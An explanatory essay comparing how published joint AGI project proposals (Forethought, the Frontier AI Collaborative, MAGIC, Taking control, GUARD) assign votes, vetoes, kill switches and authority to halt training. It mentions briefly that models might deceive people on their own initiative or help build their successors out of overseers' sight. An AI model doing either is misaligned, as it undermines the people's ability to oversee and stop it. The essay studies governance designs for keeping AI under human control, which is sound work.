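# How published joint AGI project proposals allocate votes, vetoes and safety authority

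## What a joint AGI project must decide

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all economically useful cognitive work. Some definitions are stricter than others. *An international project to develop AGI*, a design note from the research organisation Forethought, uses a demanding one, which requires the system to do essentially every useful task that people do, and to do it more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. In a joint AGI project, the governments of several countries sponsor and oversee the work of building such a system. Several authors have published designs for one since 2023. Anyone drafting such a design has to decide who votes, who can block a decision and who can order the work to stop.

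In a company, managers decide what to train and when to sell it, and they answer to a board, to investors and to the law of the country they work in. Governments can still intervene from outside. Leicht recounts in *The Moonshot* (2026) that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, and allied countries lost access as a side effect. In a national project, one government makes the choices that managers make in a company. Other countries may supply chips, money or staff, but they have no vote. In a joint project, several governments share these choices, so they need a procedure for settling disagreements.

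An inspection agency sets standards for AI developers and checks whether they comply, but does not build AI itself. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) assigns regulation and development to separate bodies: an Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and possibly monitor compliance, while a Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire advanced AI and distribute it. Forethought similarly distinguishes its project from "an IAEA for AI", a reference to the International Atomic Energy Agency. However, a joint project may also regulate its members. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual measure of training computation), a type of limit called a compute threshold.

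Forethought's case for a joint project is largely that a short monopoly on AGI would let the developer slow down, and that no single country would own the result. Even pauses of a few months could be very valuable, but that benefit depends on the members being able to agree to pause, which depends on the voting rules. Forethought is tentative about the idea. Its note lists bureaucracy, worse decisions and concentrated power as reasons to prefer well-regulated companies, and its author has grown more hesitant since the first draft.

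As of early December 2026, no government had publicly adopted a design for a joint AGI project. Private companies build the frontier models, mostly in the United States and China, and no other country can match those two alone, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The agreements governments reached that autumn concern rules, talks and supplies. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Six governments and ten companies backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security", which neither the United States nor China had signed when BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree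 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in November that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Europe has come closest to building something jointly. The European Commission described its InvestAI partnership for large computing centres as "akin to a CERN for AI" (European Commission, 2025). On 2 December 2026, seven European states and the Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a shared research laboratory that does not exist yet (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, the fullest account of the plan, puts the first phase at over €1 billion in money and computing time and mentions neither an AGI goal nor a voting rule.

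### The decisions in the life of one model

Before any training, the members have to choose who does the work. Forethought would contract one or more existing companies. EFAI's founders plan a non-profit laboratory that recruits its own researchers, picks the projects and divides the computing time, with a consortium of states as its shareholder. The choice is probably harder to reverse than it looks, because a contractor's staff soon know things about the system that no government delegate knows, and replacing them halfway through would delay the project by months.

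Next the project must *approve a training run*, the computation that produces a model. A large run uses many chips for weeks or months. Developers save copies of the model during the run, called checkpoints, and can test each one. The project can therefore approve the whole run, or approve it only up to the next checkpoint, where someone must decide whether to *continue*. To *pause* is to stop the computation and keep the latest copy so that training can resume later. The main drawbacks are idle chips and lost time. A company's management can decide to pause on its own, as OpenAI's did with its latest models in September 2026, but a joint project needs a rule for who decides.

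An organisation usually uses a finished model internally before releasing it. During this *internal deployment*, the model writes code, runs experiments and perhaps helps to train its successor, out of outsiders' sight. For a system near AGI, whether to allow this may be the most important decision of all, since a model that can do researchers' work can speed up all later development. Forethought's proposal addresses this risk in members' own laboratories, where inspectors would verify that large models do not gain the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Yet its list of "major decisions", which need a larger majority, has a single entry for "when to deploy a model" and does not separate internal use from external. If members take "deploy" to mean "sell", the model could do research for months before anyone votes.

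*External deployment* lets outside users work with the model through an interface that the project controls and can withdraw. *Releasing the weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, differs from the other decisions in being final, because anyone who holds a copy can run the model. *Moving the weights*, say to a data centre in another member state, is nearly final, since the project then relies on that state not to make a copy. Forethought would add a technical lock to the vote by encrypting the weights and giving each founding member a part.

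Last, the members must decide whom to admit and whom to expel. Each admission or expulsion changes the balance of every later vote. Forethought's proposal lists excluding a willing applicant as a major decision. It doesn't list expelling an existing member, though "enforcement" of the agreements might cover that, and it doesn't list starting or pausing the project's own training runs. Instead, a two-thirds majority of the votes would adopt a policy that ties development to safety conditions. How much that policy settles depends on its terms for a run already under way.

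### Votes and vetoes among four members

In weighted voting, members hold unequal shares of the votes, for example in proportion to investment or to use of the service. In a hypothetical project, A holds 50 of 100 votes, B and C hold 20 each, and D holds 10. Forethought ties votes to equity, each member's share of ownership.

Under a simple majority, a motion needs more than 50 of the 100 votes. A has 50, and B, C and D have 50 between them, so A cannot pass anything alone and nothing passes without A. A therefore has a veto, though no clause grants one. The balance is sensitive to small changes in the shares. If one vote moved from B to A, A could pass every ordinary motion alone. The rules can also grant a veto explicitly. A clause such as "No model goes to outside users without D's consent" would let D, with a tenth of the votes, stop every external deployment.

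D is surprisingly influential under a simple majority. A can reach a majority with any one partner, so D's 10 votes help A as much as B's 20 would.

A supermajority is a required share above one half. At two thirds, A can pass a motion with B or with C (70 votes) but not with D (60). D's votes now never change a result, because any group that falls short without them still falls short with them. B and C, with 40 votes between them, now form a blocking minority, a group with enough votes to stop a decision.

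A double majority requires a motion to win the support of a set share of the members as well as a set share of the votes. If a motion needs two thirds of the votes and three of the four members, A and B can no longer pass it alone and must win over C or D, so the smallest member can again affect the outcome. Forethought's summary includes a rule of this type for major decisions, which require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

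| Rule | Smallest groups that can pass a motion | Smallest groups that can block one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than half of the votes | A+B, A+C, A+D | A; B+C+D |
| Two thirds of the votes | A+B, A+C | A; B+C |
| Two thirds of the votes and three of four members | A+B+C, A+B+D, A+C+D | A; B+C, B+D, C+D |

A is the only member that can block alone under all three rules. The rules differ in how many partners A needs and which ones it can ignore.

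If the project expels C and C's 20 votes lapse, A holds 62.5 per cent of the remaining 80 votes and can pass ordinary motions alone. To pass a motion that requires two thirds, A needs the support of either B or D, so B can block it only with D's help. B therefore has a reason to oppose the expulsion even if B thinks C deserved it.

### Starting, stopping and deadlock

The four members could disagree about a training run, with A and D wanting it and B and C thinking it is dangerous. A and D have 60 votes together, and B and C have 40. If every decision requires two thirds of the votes, A and D can't start the run, but B and C can't stop it if it is already under way.

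Cautious members can win a vote on starting a run and lose a vote on stopping one, even if nobody changes sides and the threshold stays the same. A veto blocks whatever change is proposed, so it can prevent a new run from starting but can also keep an existing one going.

A joint AGI project must decide what happens when no motion passes. In a deadlock, the members who prefer this default outcome get it without persuading anyone. Drafters can make the default either continuing or stopping. For example, if each approval lasts only until the next checkpoint and renewing it takes a two-thirds vote, then A and D, who are seven votes short, cannot continue a training run that is already under way.

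A high threshold makes it harder to launch a run if launching needs a vote, but harder to halt one if halting needs a vote, so it is not by itself a safety measure. The default also matters under a simple majority. If A votes against the other three, the vote ties at 50 to 50 and the default applies. A can therefore keep a run going against the wishes of all its partners if runs continue by default, or end one they all want if runs lapse by default.

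A drafter who worries mostly about accidents can make training runs hard to start and easy to stop. Each member could have the power to halt a run alone, or that power could go to a safety authority, a person or body that may refuse, halt or set conditions on training or deployment on safety grounds. Forethought proposes something close to the first option. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches built into the data centres. Forethought concedes in its note that the United States might not accept this.

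One objection to making stops easy is that members could use them as a bargaining tool. D could halt a run to get better terms on chip supplies, and if rivals outside the project are training too, each week of delay shrinks the members' lead. A time limit would reduce this problem. For example, D might be allowed to stop a run for thirty days, after which it would resume unless two thirds voted to extend the pause. But the run would then continue by default, and A alone could block an extension, so D could only be sure of a thirty-day pause. Whether that is long enough depends on what the project can learn about the model in that time, which no voting rule can determine in advance.

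Six questions therefore apply to every published design:

1. Who votes, and with what share?
2. Who can block a decision, by a written clause or by arithmetic?
3. Who approves a training run, and does the approval expire?
4. Who approves deployment, inside the project and outside it?
5. Who can order a stop, and who can lift it?
6. What happens if the members do not agree?

An answer for one decision does not carry over to another. A proposal can specify in detail how members vote on releasing a model without specifying who may interrupt its training. If it also leaves the sixth question open, a prospective member that knows the exact vote shares still cannot tell whether a deadlock would protect or expose it.

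## The Frontier AI Collaborative (2023)

The Frontier AI Collaborative is the earliest of the main designs. Ho and colleagues, a group of eleven that included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, outlined it in July 2023 as one of four possible international institutions for AI. It would be a public-private partnership that acquires or develops frontier AI and gives member countries access to it. They write about "advanced AI systems", meaning highly capable, general-purpose systems, and do not make AGI the goal. The Collaborative would therefore become a joint AGI project only if it built its own models and kept improving them.

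One aim of the Collaborative is to spread the benefits of AI. Companies may build systems that work badly in some languages and regions, charge prices that poorer societies can't pay, or withhold the deep access that local developers need. The Collaborative would pool money from its members and development programmes, obtain more suitable systems and price them fairly. It would also pay for education and infrastructure, since access helps little without them.

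The other aim, which the authors call more speculative, is legitimate international access to powerful AI. States could join and use the technology in return for accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A well-equipped neutral coalition might also ease a race between states, because each would lose less by falling behind. The Collaborative's experts would get a head start on studying the likely threats from other AI systems, and could use its models to fix security holes in critical infrastructure or check whether states comply with AI rules.

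### Buying or building

Ho and colleagues are unsure whether the Collaborative should develop anything. In a table, they rate whether each function of an international institution could contribute to four objectives. They give "Develop Frontier AI" a "maybe" for spreading beneficial technology, safe development and use, and managing geopolitical risk, and a "no" for harmonising regulation. They give distributing AI a "yes" for spreading beneficial technology.

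How much the members have to govern depends on how the Collaborative gets its models. If it rents access from a company, the company approves the training run and the Collaborative decides only who may use the model and on what terms. The company's home government can also cut off access, as the United States did with Fable 5. If the Collaborative funds a developer, it can attach conditions to the money. Its members have to decide when a run starts and stops only if the Collaborative trains models itself.

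### What the authors say about control

Ho and colleagues want the Collaborative to have a clear mandate and purpose. Its members would need to understand the risks of present and future models, and what those risks mean for distribution and security, especially for moving model weights. The Collaborative might have to exclude states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only states that have joined a governance regime.

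The paper does not give the Collaborative a board, a voting rule or a veto, or name anyone who could approve or stop a training run or a deployment. The nearest thing to a decision rule is in a footnote about a different institution, the Commission on Frontier AI, which would assess the science. The footnote suggests that the Commission could approve key documents by consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

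The gap is understandable in a survey of four institutions that the authors present as idealised models, but it matters because they expect the Collaborative to reduce geopolitical instability only if it is "legitimately governed". A government can't judge that without knowing how members would make decisions. The conditions they give apply mainly at admission. A state could join in good faith and later use the Collaborative's AI for military purposes, and someone would then have to decide whether to cut off its access.

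### How the precedents would decide

Ho and colleagues suggest that the Collaborative could draw on Gavi, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, and the Atomic Development Authority proposed after the Second World War. They do not discuss how these bodies make decisions, although Gavi, the fuel bank and the Authority are very different models.

**Gavi** pays for vaccines in poor countries. Its statutes (Gavi, 2018) give five board seats to donor governments and five to developing countries. The World Health Organization (WHO), UNICEF, the World Bank and the Gates Foundation have one each. Another four go to civil society, research institutes and two groups of vaccine makers. Nine independent members bring the total to 27 votes. The chief executive sits on the board without a vote. Gavi listed the same division of seats in May 2026. The board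 tries to reach consensus, but if it fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

If all 27 members vote, a motion needs 18 votes, so ten members can block it. Neither the donor governments nor the developing countries can block a motion on their own, but the two groups can together. The quorum is 14, and if only 14 members vote, five can block a motion, so the donors could have a veto at a poorly attended meeting.

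Larger donations don't bring extra votes on Gavi's board. The Gates Foundation had committed $4.1 billion by June 2022 (Klabbers, 2025, *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance*), but it has one seat. Klabbers also reports that in 2011 the board sent the vaccine makers out of the room before discussing whether to fund new vaccines, because they had a financial interest. They objected that they had useful knowledge, such as how long production takes, and the board later let them speak and answer questions but not vote. Under the same rule, an AI company on the Collaborative's board could advise on a contract for its own model but not vote on it.

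Decisions by Gavi's board do not bind the organisations that sit on it. A Collaborative with a similar board could therefore refuse to buy a model, but it could not order a company to stop training one. It could still influence development by promising to buy a model that has not yet been trained, provided the model passes an outside body's safety tests. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation made a similar commitment when they pledged $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines that met set criteria, and WHO assessed the vaccines' quality and safety.

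The main drawback of such a board is that it acts slowly. Under Gavi's *Board and Board Committee Operating Procedures* (2020), the chair must normally give two business days' notice even of an urgent meeting. A decision without a meeting requires every voting member's consent, so each member has a veto, and members have at least eight business days to reply. These delays are probably tolerable for vaccine funding, but a training run could progress substantially in eight days.

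The IAEA fuel bank holds a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries that can't get reactor fuel any other way. Members do not vote on individual requests. By the IAEA's account, its Director General decides whether a request meets criteria that the agency's Board of Governors approved. The country must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which the agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency must have found no diversion of declared material, and the Board must not be considering any safeguards issue about that country. The default is therefore to refuse delivery while such an issue is unresolved.

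A Collaborative run like the fuel bank would put one official in charge of distribution, under rules agreed in advance. That official would check a state's conduct at each request, which would catch some states that turned to military use after joining. But model weights don't run out as reactor fuel does, so a state with a copy could keep using it without making another request. The analogy fits better if the Collaborative offers access through an interface that it can switch off. The analogy doesn't help with training models, because the fuel bank only stores uranium.

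One criticism of the fuel bank carries over to AI. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* reported that John Ritch, a former US ambassador to the IAEA, doubted the bank would ever be needed. He noted that no one had explained why governments would refuse fuel to a country that kept its commitments and then supply it through the agency. The fuel bank partly answers this because the IAEA owns the stock and is responsible for protecting it, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA agrees on establishment of int’l nuclear fuel bank*. A Collaborative that rented models from American companies would have no such reserve. If it held its own weights, it would be less exposed to a refusal, but it would still need chips to run them and newer models to replace them.

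Goldschmidt (2009), a former Deputy Director General of the IAEA, found it "remarkable" that the proposed eligibility criteria included no nuclear safety or security requirements. The criteria the IAEA now lists also include none, but its safety standards and physical protection measures must apply to the uranium after delivery. A state's clean record would similarly show little about whether it can protect an AI model from theft.

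The Atomic Development Authority would have had far more power than either body. Bernard Baruch proposed it for the United States in a speech at the United Nations in June 1946 (reproduced in Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The Authority would own or manage all atomic activities that might endanger world security, and license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it had to lead the field in order to recognise dangerous work by others. MAGIC would also ban advanced AI development outside a single project, whereas Ho and colleagues would let the Collaborative work alongside private developers.

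Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto penalties. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy, saying "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". His main reason was speed, as he estimated that a state which seized one of the Authority's plants might produce a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He wanted a simple majority to decide on penalties, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

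Baruch's rule applies only to punishing violators. He left the Authority's powers and limits to a later charter, and his speech includes no procedure for voting on the Authority's own research. A joint AGI project could therefore adopt the whole rule and still let one member block every training run.

Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic". The UN Atomic Energy Commission nevertheless adopted a report that included the clause on 30 December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, expected the Soviet delegate to oppose it in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The plan never took effect. A state with a veto can use it to block the veto's removal, so a new project is more likely to avoid vetoes if its founders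 leave them out of the first treaty.

The table applies each precedent to a member that breaks its promise and uses the Collaborative's model for military purposes.

| Precedent | What the body controls | Who would act against the member | Who could prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gavi | Money for vaccines | The board, by consensus or a two-thirds vote | Ten of the 27 voting members, if all vote |
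| IAEA fuel bank | A stock of uranium | The Director General, by refusing the next request | No single member, but the refusal must rest on the approved criteria |
| Atomic Development Authority | All dangerous atomic activity | A simple majority, by imposing penalties | Half of the votes, but no single member |

### Sharing access without spreading danger

Ho and colleagues doubt that the Collaborative could share AI widely without also spreading dangerous technology. The most powerful systems may be dual-use, meaning usable for harm as well as good, and hard to contain. Outsiders can imitate a widely deployed model by studying its answers, or try to copy its weights from the systems that run it. The problem is worst for protective uses, since a model that can defend against dangerous AI is probably dangerous itself. Ho and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the Collaborative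 could keep its technology under legitimate control.

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" also gives only qualified support to the aim of spreading AI's benefits. Poorer societies lack much more than access to models, and other development programmes might help them more for the same money. Giving local developers deep access to models would help spread the benefits, but it would also make the models easier to copy, which is why companies restrict such access.

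The voting rule could make the problem worse. If most members join to get access, they will tend to vote for more of it, and a simple majority would then favour wide release, perhaps even of the weights. A high voting threshold for releasing weights would help, provided they remain unreleased when a vote fails.

The Collaborative could also admit fewer states. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* leaves open which states would have to be excluded, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) limits a later public-private partnership to the United States and its liberal democratic allies. Fewer governments would then have to trust each other with the models. But a US-led alliance would not be neutral, and it would give China little reason to race less.

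### The AI Safety Project

Ho and colleagues propose a separate institution for safety research, the AI Safety Project, modeled on large scientific collaborations such as CERN. Leading researchers would get engineers, computing power and access to advanced models so they can work on making AI more reliable and harder to misuse.

The Project would depend on developers for access to their models. Developers might refuse, because visiting researchers could copy the weights or learn how to build a similar system. The paper suggests keeping sensitive information in separate compartments and doing some testing through an interface. Research on a model's inner workings requires the weights, but older models may be good enough. The Project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they may be more useful. Joint appointments could reduce that problem.

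Under the proposal, the Safety Project has no authority over developers. If its researchers found a dangerous capability, they could warn the company, but they couldn't halt a training run or block a release, and a company that disliked their findings could end their access. Ho and colleagues also expect the Collaborative to do its own safety research, and think it could become a leading Safety Project. Its researchers would then work much closer to the models, but they would still need a rule allowing them to stop a model.

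## MAGIC (2023) and GUARD (2024): one permitted developer

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Three months after Ho and colleagues outlined the Frontier AI Collaborative, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed MAGIC in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They note that AGI has no agreed definition and quote OpenAI's: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In practice, a limit on computation rather than a definition of AGI would determine which work only MAGIC could do.

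They argue for a monopoly mainly because an audit of a finished model comes too late if the model becomes dangerous during training. They therefore want constant oversight of training and a way to abort a run that shows signs of dangerous capabilities. They think this requires all such training to happen in one centralised facility, with a ban everywhere else.

### A wide ban and a small laboratory

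Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. The ban would make it exclusive. Member governments would order cloud-computing providers to prevent any training run above a set size, and would check that other members did the same. Because companies could eventually buy enough chips to avoid the cloud providers, members would also track advanced chips. They would withhold chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment from states that stayed out of the treaty and from members that broke it. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue as before.

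The laboratory's researchers would start by experimenting with the largest models of the time, at the level of GPT-4, and look for designs that are easier to understand and limit. Their first goal would be a model that is no more capable than existing ones but provably safe. They would not build more capable models until they had achieved this, and would then proceed slowly.

MAGIC's security rules resemble those of a weapons laboratory. Its computers would have no internet connection, and its scientists would work in separate compartments under background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". A scientist who revealed secrets could go to prison, and one who left could not work on similar projects elsewhere. The laboratory would need a neutral location, possibly a country like Singapore.

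MAGIC would be collective in that any state could join and share the benefits. The United States and China could lead it with a first group of supporters. The authors expect the early benefits to be scientific results, such as new medical treatments, which MAGIC could give to every member at little extra cost. They concede that open membership conflicts with security, so they propose broad participation in the ban but would limit who takes part in the most advanced research. MAGIC would choose researchers for their expertise, after checking them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and would try to represent many countries.

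Most members would therefore promise not to train large models and would see little of the research done on their behalf. Many would give up little by making this promise. The paper cites an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough computing power to train a leading model. The United States and China would give up far more, so they would probably ask for the most control in return. Hausenloy and colleagues say that states which would otherwise be sidelined could "meaningfully influence the direction of AI development", but they propose no vote through which any state could do so.

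MAGIC suggests a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which was already low in 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, twenty times the limit. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which it released in July 2024 with weights that anyone can download. Forethought's draft treaty would require approval only above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MAGIC limit. Adopting the MAGIC limit now would ban the training of models that are several generations old. It would not affect existing copies of those models, because the ban covers training runs and has no rule for recalling weights.

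The gap would grow, since the MAGIC paper expects the limit to be lowered over time. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a fixed limit would gradually let more dangerous models through. Each reduction would make some lawful projects illegal and extend MAGIC's monopoly. The paper doesn't name who would decide on these reductions, which the affected companies and states would want to know.

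### "Proven safe" without a judge

The most important rule for MAGIC's own work is that the consortium would halt development if a model were "not proven safe", and resume only when new findings justified it. This default is unusually cautious because nobody has to win a vote to stop work.

But Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who would decide whether the proof is good enough, and they give MAGIC no board, voting rule or veto. They say they do not address the political feasibility of a moratorium or the detailed rules for enforcing one, but that caveat is about the ban on outsiders, not how MAGIC would judge its own models.

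The judge would have a great deal of discretion, because nobody knows how to prove that a large AI model is safe the way a mathematician proves a theorem. The MAGIC paper says there is little empirical evidence yet for safer designs. If "proven" is meant strictly, MAGIC would probably stop at its first stage and might never build AGI. If it means "supported by strong evidence", experts who look at the same tests could reasonably disagree, so the outcome could depend on who is chosen as judge.

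MAGIC's own scientists would understand the evidence best, but their work depends on the project continuing. Member governments would be more independent of the laboratory, but they would need a voting rule. In the four-member project described earlier, A holds 50 of the 100 votes and a motion needs more than half, so no motion can pass without A. A alone could therefore reject any proof if governments had to approve each one, or protect any verdict by the scientists if it stood unless governments overturned it. Both arrangements are compatible with the rule that MAGIC stops unless a model is proven safe.

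MAGIC would release scientific results only after someone verified that they posed no safety risk. It would move from narrow to general-purpose systems once its systems were "deemed to be sufficiently safe". It would also vet research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries, because a technique for making small models safer might make large ones more powerful.

The monopoly makes errors in these decisions more serious. Other laboratories could not lawfully continue safe work that MAGIC stopped, and they would have no comparable model with which to discover that MAGIC was continuing dangerous work. But MAGIC could pause for a year without a lawful competitor catching up, so its members would have less reason to rush decisions than members of a project with rivals. This depends on the ban working, and a state that suspected secret training abroad might still push MAGIC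 to continue.

### What *Taking control* adds

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), published the same month, also proposed MAGIC, together with a global limit on computation and compulsory safety evaluations. The current version, dated September 2025, lists only Miotti as its author. It gives MAGIC more powers and says a little more about who would use them.

The package divides AI development into three tiers. Developers could work freely below a "danger threshold". Above it, companies would have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Above a higher "moratorium threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP, only MAGIC could develop AI. MAGIC would set the acceptable risk for the middle tier, and would set and update the moratorium threshold.

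The laboratory would therefore write the rules for its potential competitors. It might lower the moratorium threshold because new algorithms had made smaller models dangerous, or because it wanted to keep a promising field to itself, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. Gavi's board took away the vote of its vaccine-maker members, who had a milder version of this conflict of interest.

Member states would have some influence over the threshold, but it is unclear how much. They would meet at least once a year and "discuss possible changes" to it, but Miotti says that MAGIC would ultimately be responsible for the decision. Under Article 6 of his companion draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), states would agree to negotiate in good faith to create an organisation that enforces the treaty and updates both thresholds, so a state could sign before learning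 whether it would have a vote on either one.

A threshold set too low would delay safe work because it bans more training, while one set too high would leave room for AGI to emerge outside MAGIC. Miotti also reverses these two risks, though the error doesn't affect his argument for a limit.

Before MAGIC may build powerful systems, "MAGIC researchers and world leaders" must have "compelling affirmative evidence" that they can do so safely. This is the proposal's closest thing to a decision rule. Taken literally, it gives the researchers and the leaders a veto each, but it does not specify which leaders count or whether all of them must agree. If all must agree, the smallest member could stop MAGIC from building any such system, whereas under a vote weighted by investment it might have no influence. The rule also covers only the decision to begin, so it is unclear whether a leader who stopped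 believing the evidence halfway through a run could end it.

Miotti is more specific about the evidence companies would have to provide. They might have to show that a model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that breaking its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. He cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent, since it requires that a reactor raise cancer risks for nearby residents by less than 0.1 per cent. Numerical limits like these would leave less discretion to whoever judges the evidence. But Miotti offers the AI criteria only as illustrations and does not apply them to MAGIC. He also acknowledges that experts do not know how to demonstrate this kind of safety.

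*Taking control* also proposes a "kill switch", a procedure in which officials would monitor AI development, raise an alarm if the risk became too high, and then stop a training run or withdraw a model from use. They would practise this regularly, and in one suggested drill a government would work with OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. Miotti variously names world leaders, regulators and governments as the users of the switch, and he includes no rule for lifting a halt.

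In the drills, officials contact a company or the firm that supplies its computing power. If the dangerous run were at MAGIC, the officials would have to stop the organisation that maintains the emergency system. They might succeed, but only if they could get information and cut the power without relying on MAGIC's management.

The table compares the two texts on the decisions that matter most.

| Decision | Test | Judge in the MAGIC paper | Judge in *Taking control* |
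| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build a more capable model | Proof or compelling evidence of safety | None named | "MAGIC researchers and world leaders", with no voting rule |
| Release scientific results | No safety risk | None named | None named |
| Change the computation limit | Progress in algorithms | None named | MAGIC, after a yearly discussion among states |
| Halt a run in an emergency | Signs of danger | None named | World leaders, regulators or governments |
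| Lift a halt | None given | None named | None named |

### GUARD and a commission outside the laboratory

Miotti and several co-authors later published a longer plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), which has three phases. In the first, countries would pass laws and create institutions strong enough to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international institutions would keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states or secret development. These institutions would include a safety commission and a research unit called GUARD. In the third, scientists would work out how to build transformative AI that stays under human control.

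The important difference between MAGIC and GUARD is the commission. In *Taking control*, one organisation does the research and sets the limits. A commission separate from the research unit could judge GUARD's safety evidence without having produced it, and could change the limit on outside training without gaining a larger monopoly for itself. The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* describes what the international institutions should achieve, but not who sits on the commission, how it votes or what it can forbid GUARD to do. Depending on those details, the commission could be a strong safety authority or a very weak one.

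If the commission had the same four member governments as the project, with the same votes, A would still hold half the votes. It could block a motion to stop GUARD, just as it could on the project's own board, even if the commission had better scientific advice.

A commission of independent experts would change more, depending on who appoints them. Suppose nine experts must approve each training run by a two-thirds majority, which is six votes. Any four can then block a run. If A appoints four experts because it pays half the costs, and they follow its instructions, A can veto every run. If the rule instead requires six votes to halt a run, the same four can keep any run going. Long fixed terms, and a rule that no government can dismiss its own appointees, would weaken A's control but not remove it, since A could still choose people who already agree with it.

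The commission's orders would also have to bind GUARD. The AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues was also outside the laboratories, but it could only warn them. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, another proposal for joint AI research, suggests a similar division of labour. A council could make the key political decisions, a commission could give scientific advice, an agency could set standards and monitor compliance, a laboratory could do the research, and a further body could settle disputes. Since this commission would only advise, the power to decide would return to the council. If states voted there by investment, a large investor could again have a veto.

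An outside commission would also need its own inspectors, with access to the models and the right to interview staff in private. Otherwise it would depend on GUARD's management for most of what it knew, and it could approve a run because it had never heard the case against it. This problem would be worse if GUARD adopted MAGIC's secrecy, because compartmentalized information and the threat of prison would make it risky for a worried scientist to speak to anyone outside.

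*A Narrow Path* includes the condition that AIs should not improve other AIs, which could take a major decision away from both the commission and GUARD. If the condition also bound GUARD, it would rule out the most worrying form of internal deployment, in which a model helps to build its successor. One reader objected that such a ban would be too unpopular to adopt, or too weak to be useful. The authors replied that they had narrowed it to "found systems", meaning those that developers obtain through mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand. According to another comment, this definition appears to cover nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT. This breadth seems less of a problem for a single research unit than for the whole economy, though the ban would deprive GUARD of a powerful research tool.

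A reader of *A Narrow Path* quoted a passage in which the AI developer, or the company that supplies its computing power, would shut down the model in an emergency if asked to. He worried that they would act slowly because a shutdown would cost them money. He suggested that the regulator hold the switch and that companies be able to sue for damages if it used the switch needlessly. He added that the plan might be to use controls built into the chips for this eventually. Giving the commission such a switch would make its authority over GUARD much more credible. A right to damages makes less sense for a publicly funded unit, but the members might still want a rule that limits a halt unless the commission explains its reasons.

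An outside commission would fill part of MAGIC's gap, because it would have less stake in the outcome than a laboratory that assesses itself. To fill the rest, MAGIC would have to specify how the commission votes, make its refusals binding, and require a run to stop if the commission cannot agree.

### One project or several

Critics who think there should be several developers might object even to a well-designed commission, mainly because they worry about concentrated power. Whoever controlled MAGIC would control the most capable AI in the world, and no company or state could lawfully build a system to match it. A dominant member might take over the project, or the host country might seize the hardware. Forethought shares this concern, although it also proposes a joint project.

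MAGIC's security rules make this worry worse. In an industry with several companies, an engineer who thinks her employer is reckless can move to a competitor, and that competitor can check the employer's public claims against its own models. MAGIC's scientists would have no competitor to move to, and no other developer could check MAGIC's claims. If MAGIC's managers began to serve one member's interests, the other members might find out late, and they would have no alternative supplier.

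Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising safety work could make it inefficient, and that a variety of groups and approaches would probably make faster progress. They suggest that MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although more sites would be harder to secure and control. A network would also help with the lack of a judge, because one laboratory could examine another's proof. It would do less to reduce the concentration of political power, because all the laboratories would belong to the same organisation.

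Defenders of a single project reply that competition is a large part of the danger. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China could end badly in three ways. A country could lose the race. The race could cause a war, for example because one side feared that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Or humanity could lose control of AI, since competitors have a reason to cut back on safety. If this is right, having several developers protects only weakly against abuse, because a developer that slows down to be careful can lose influence to one that doesn't.

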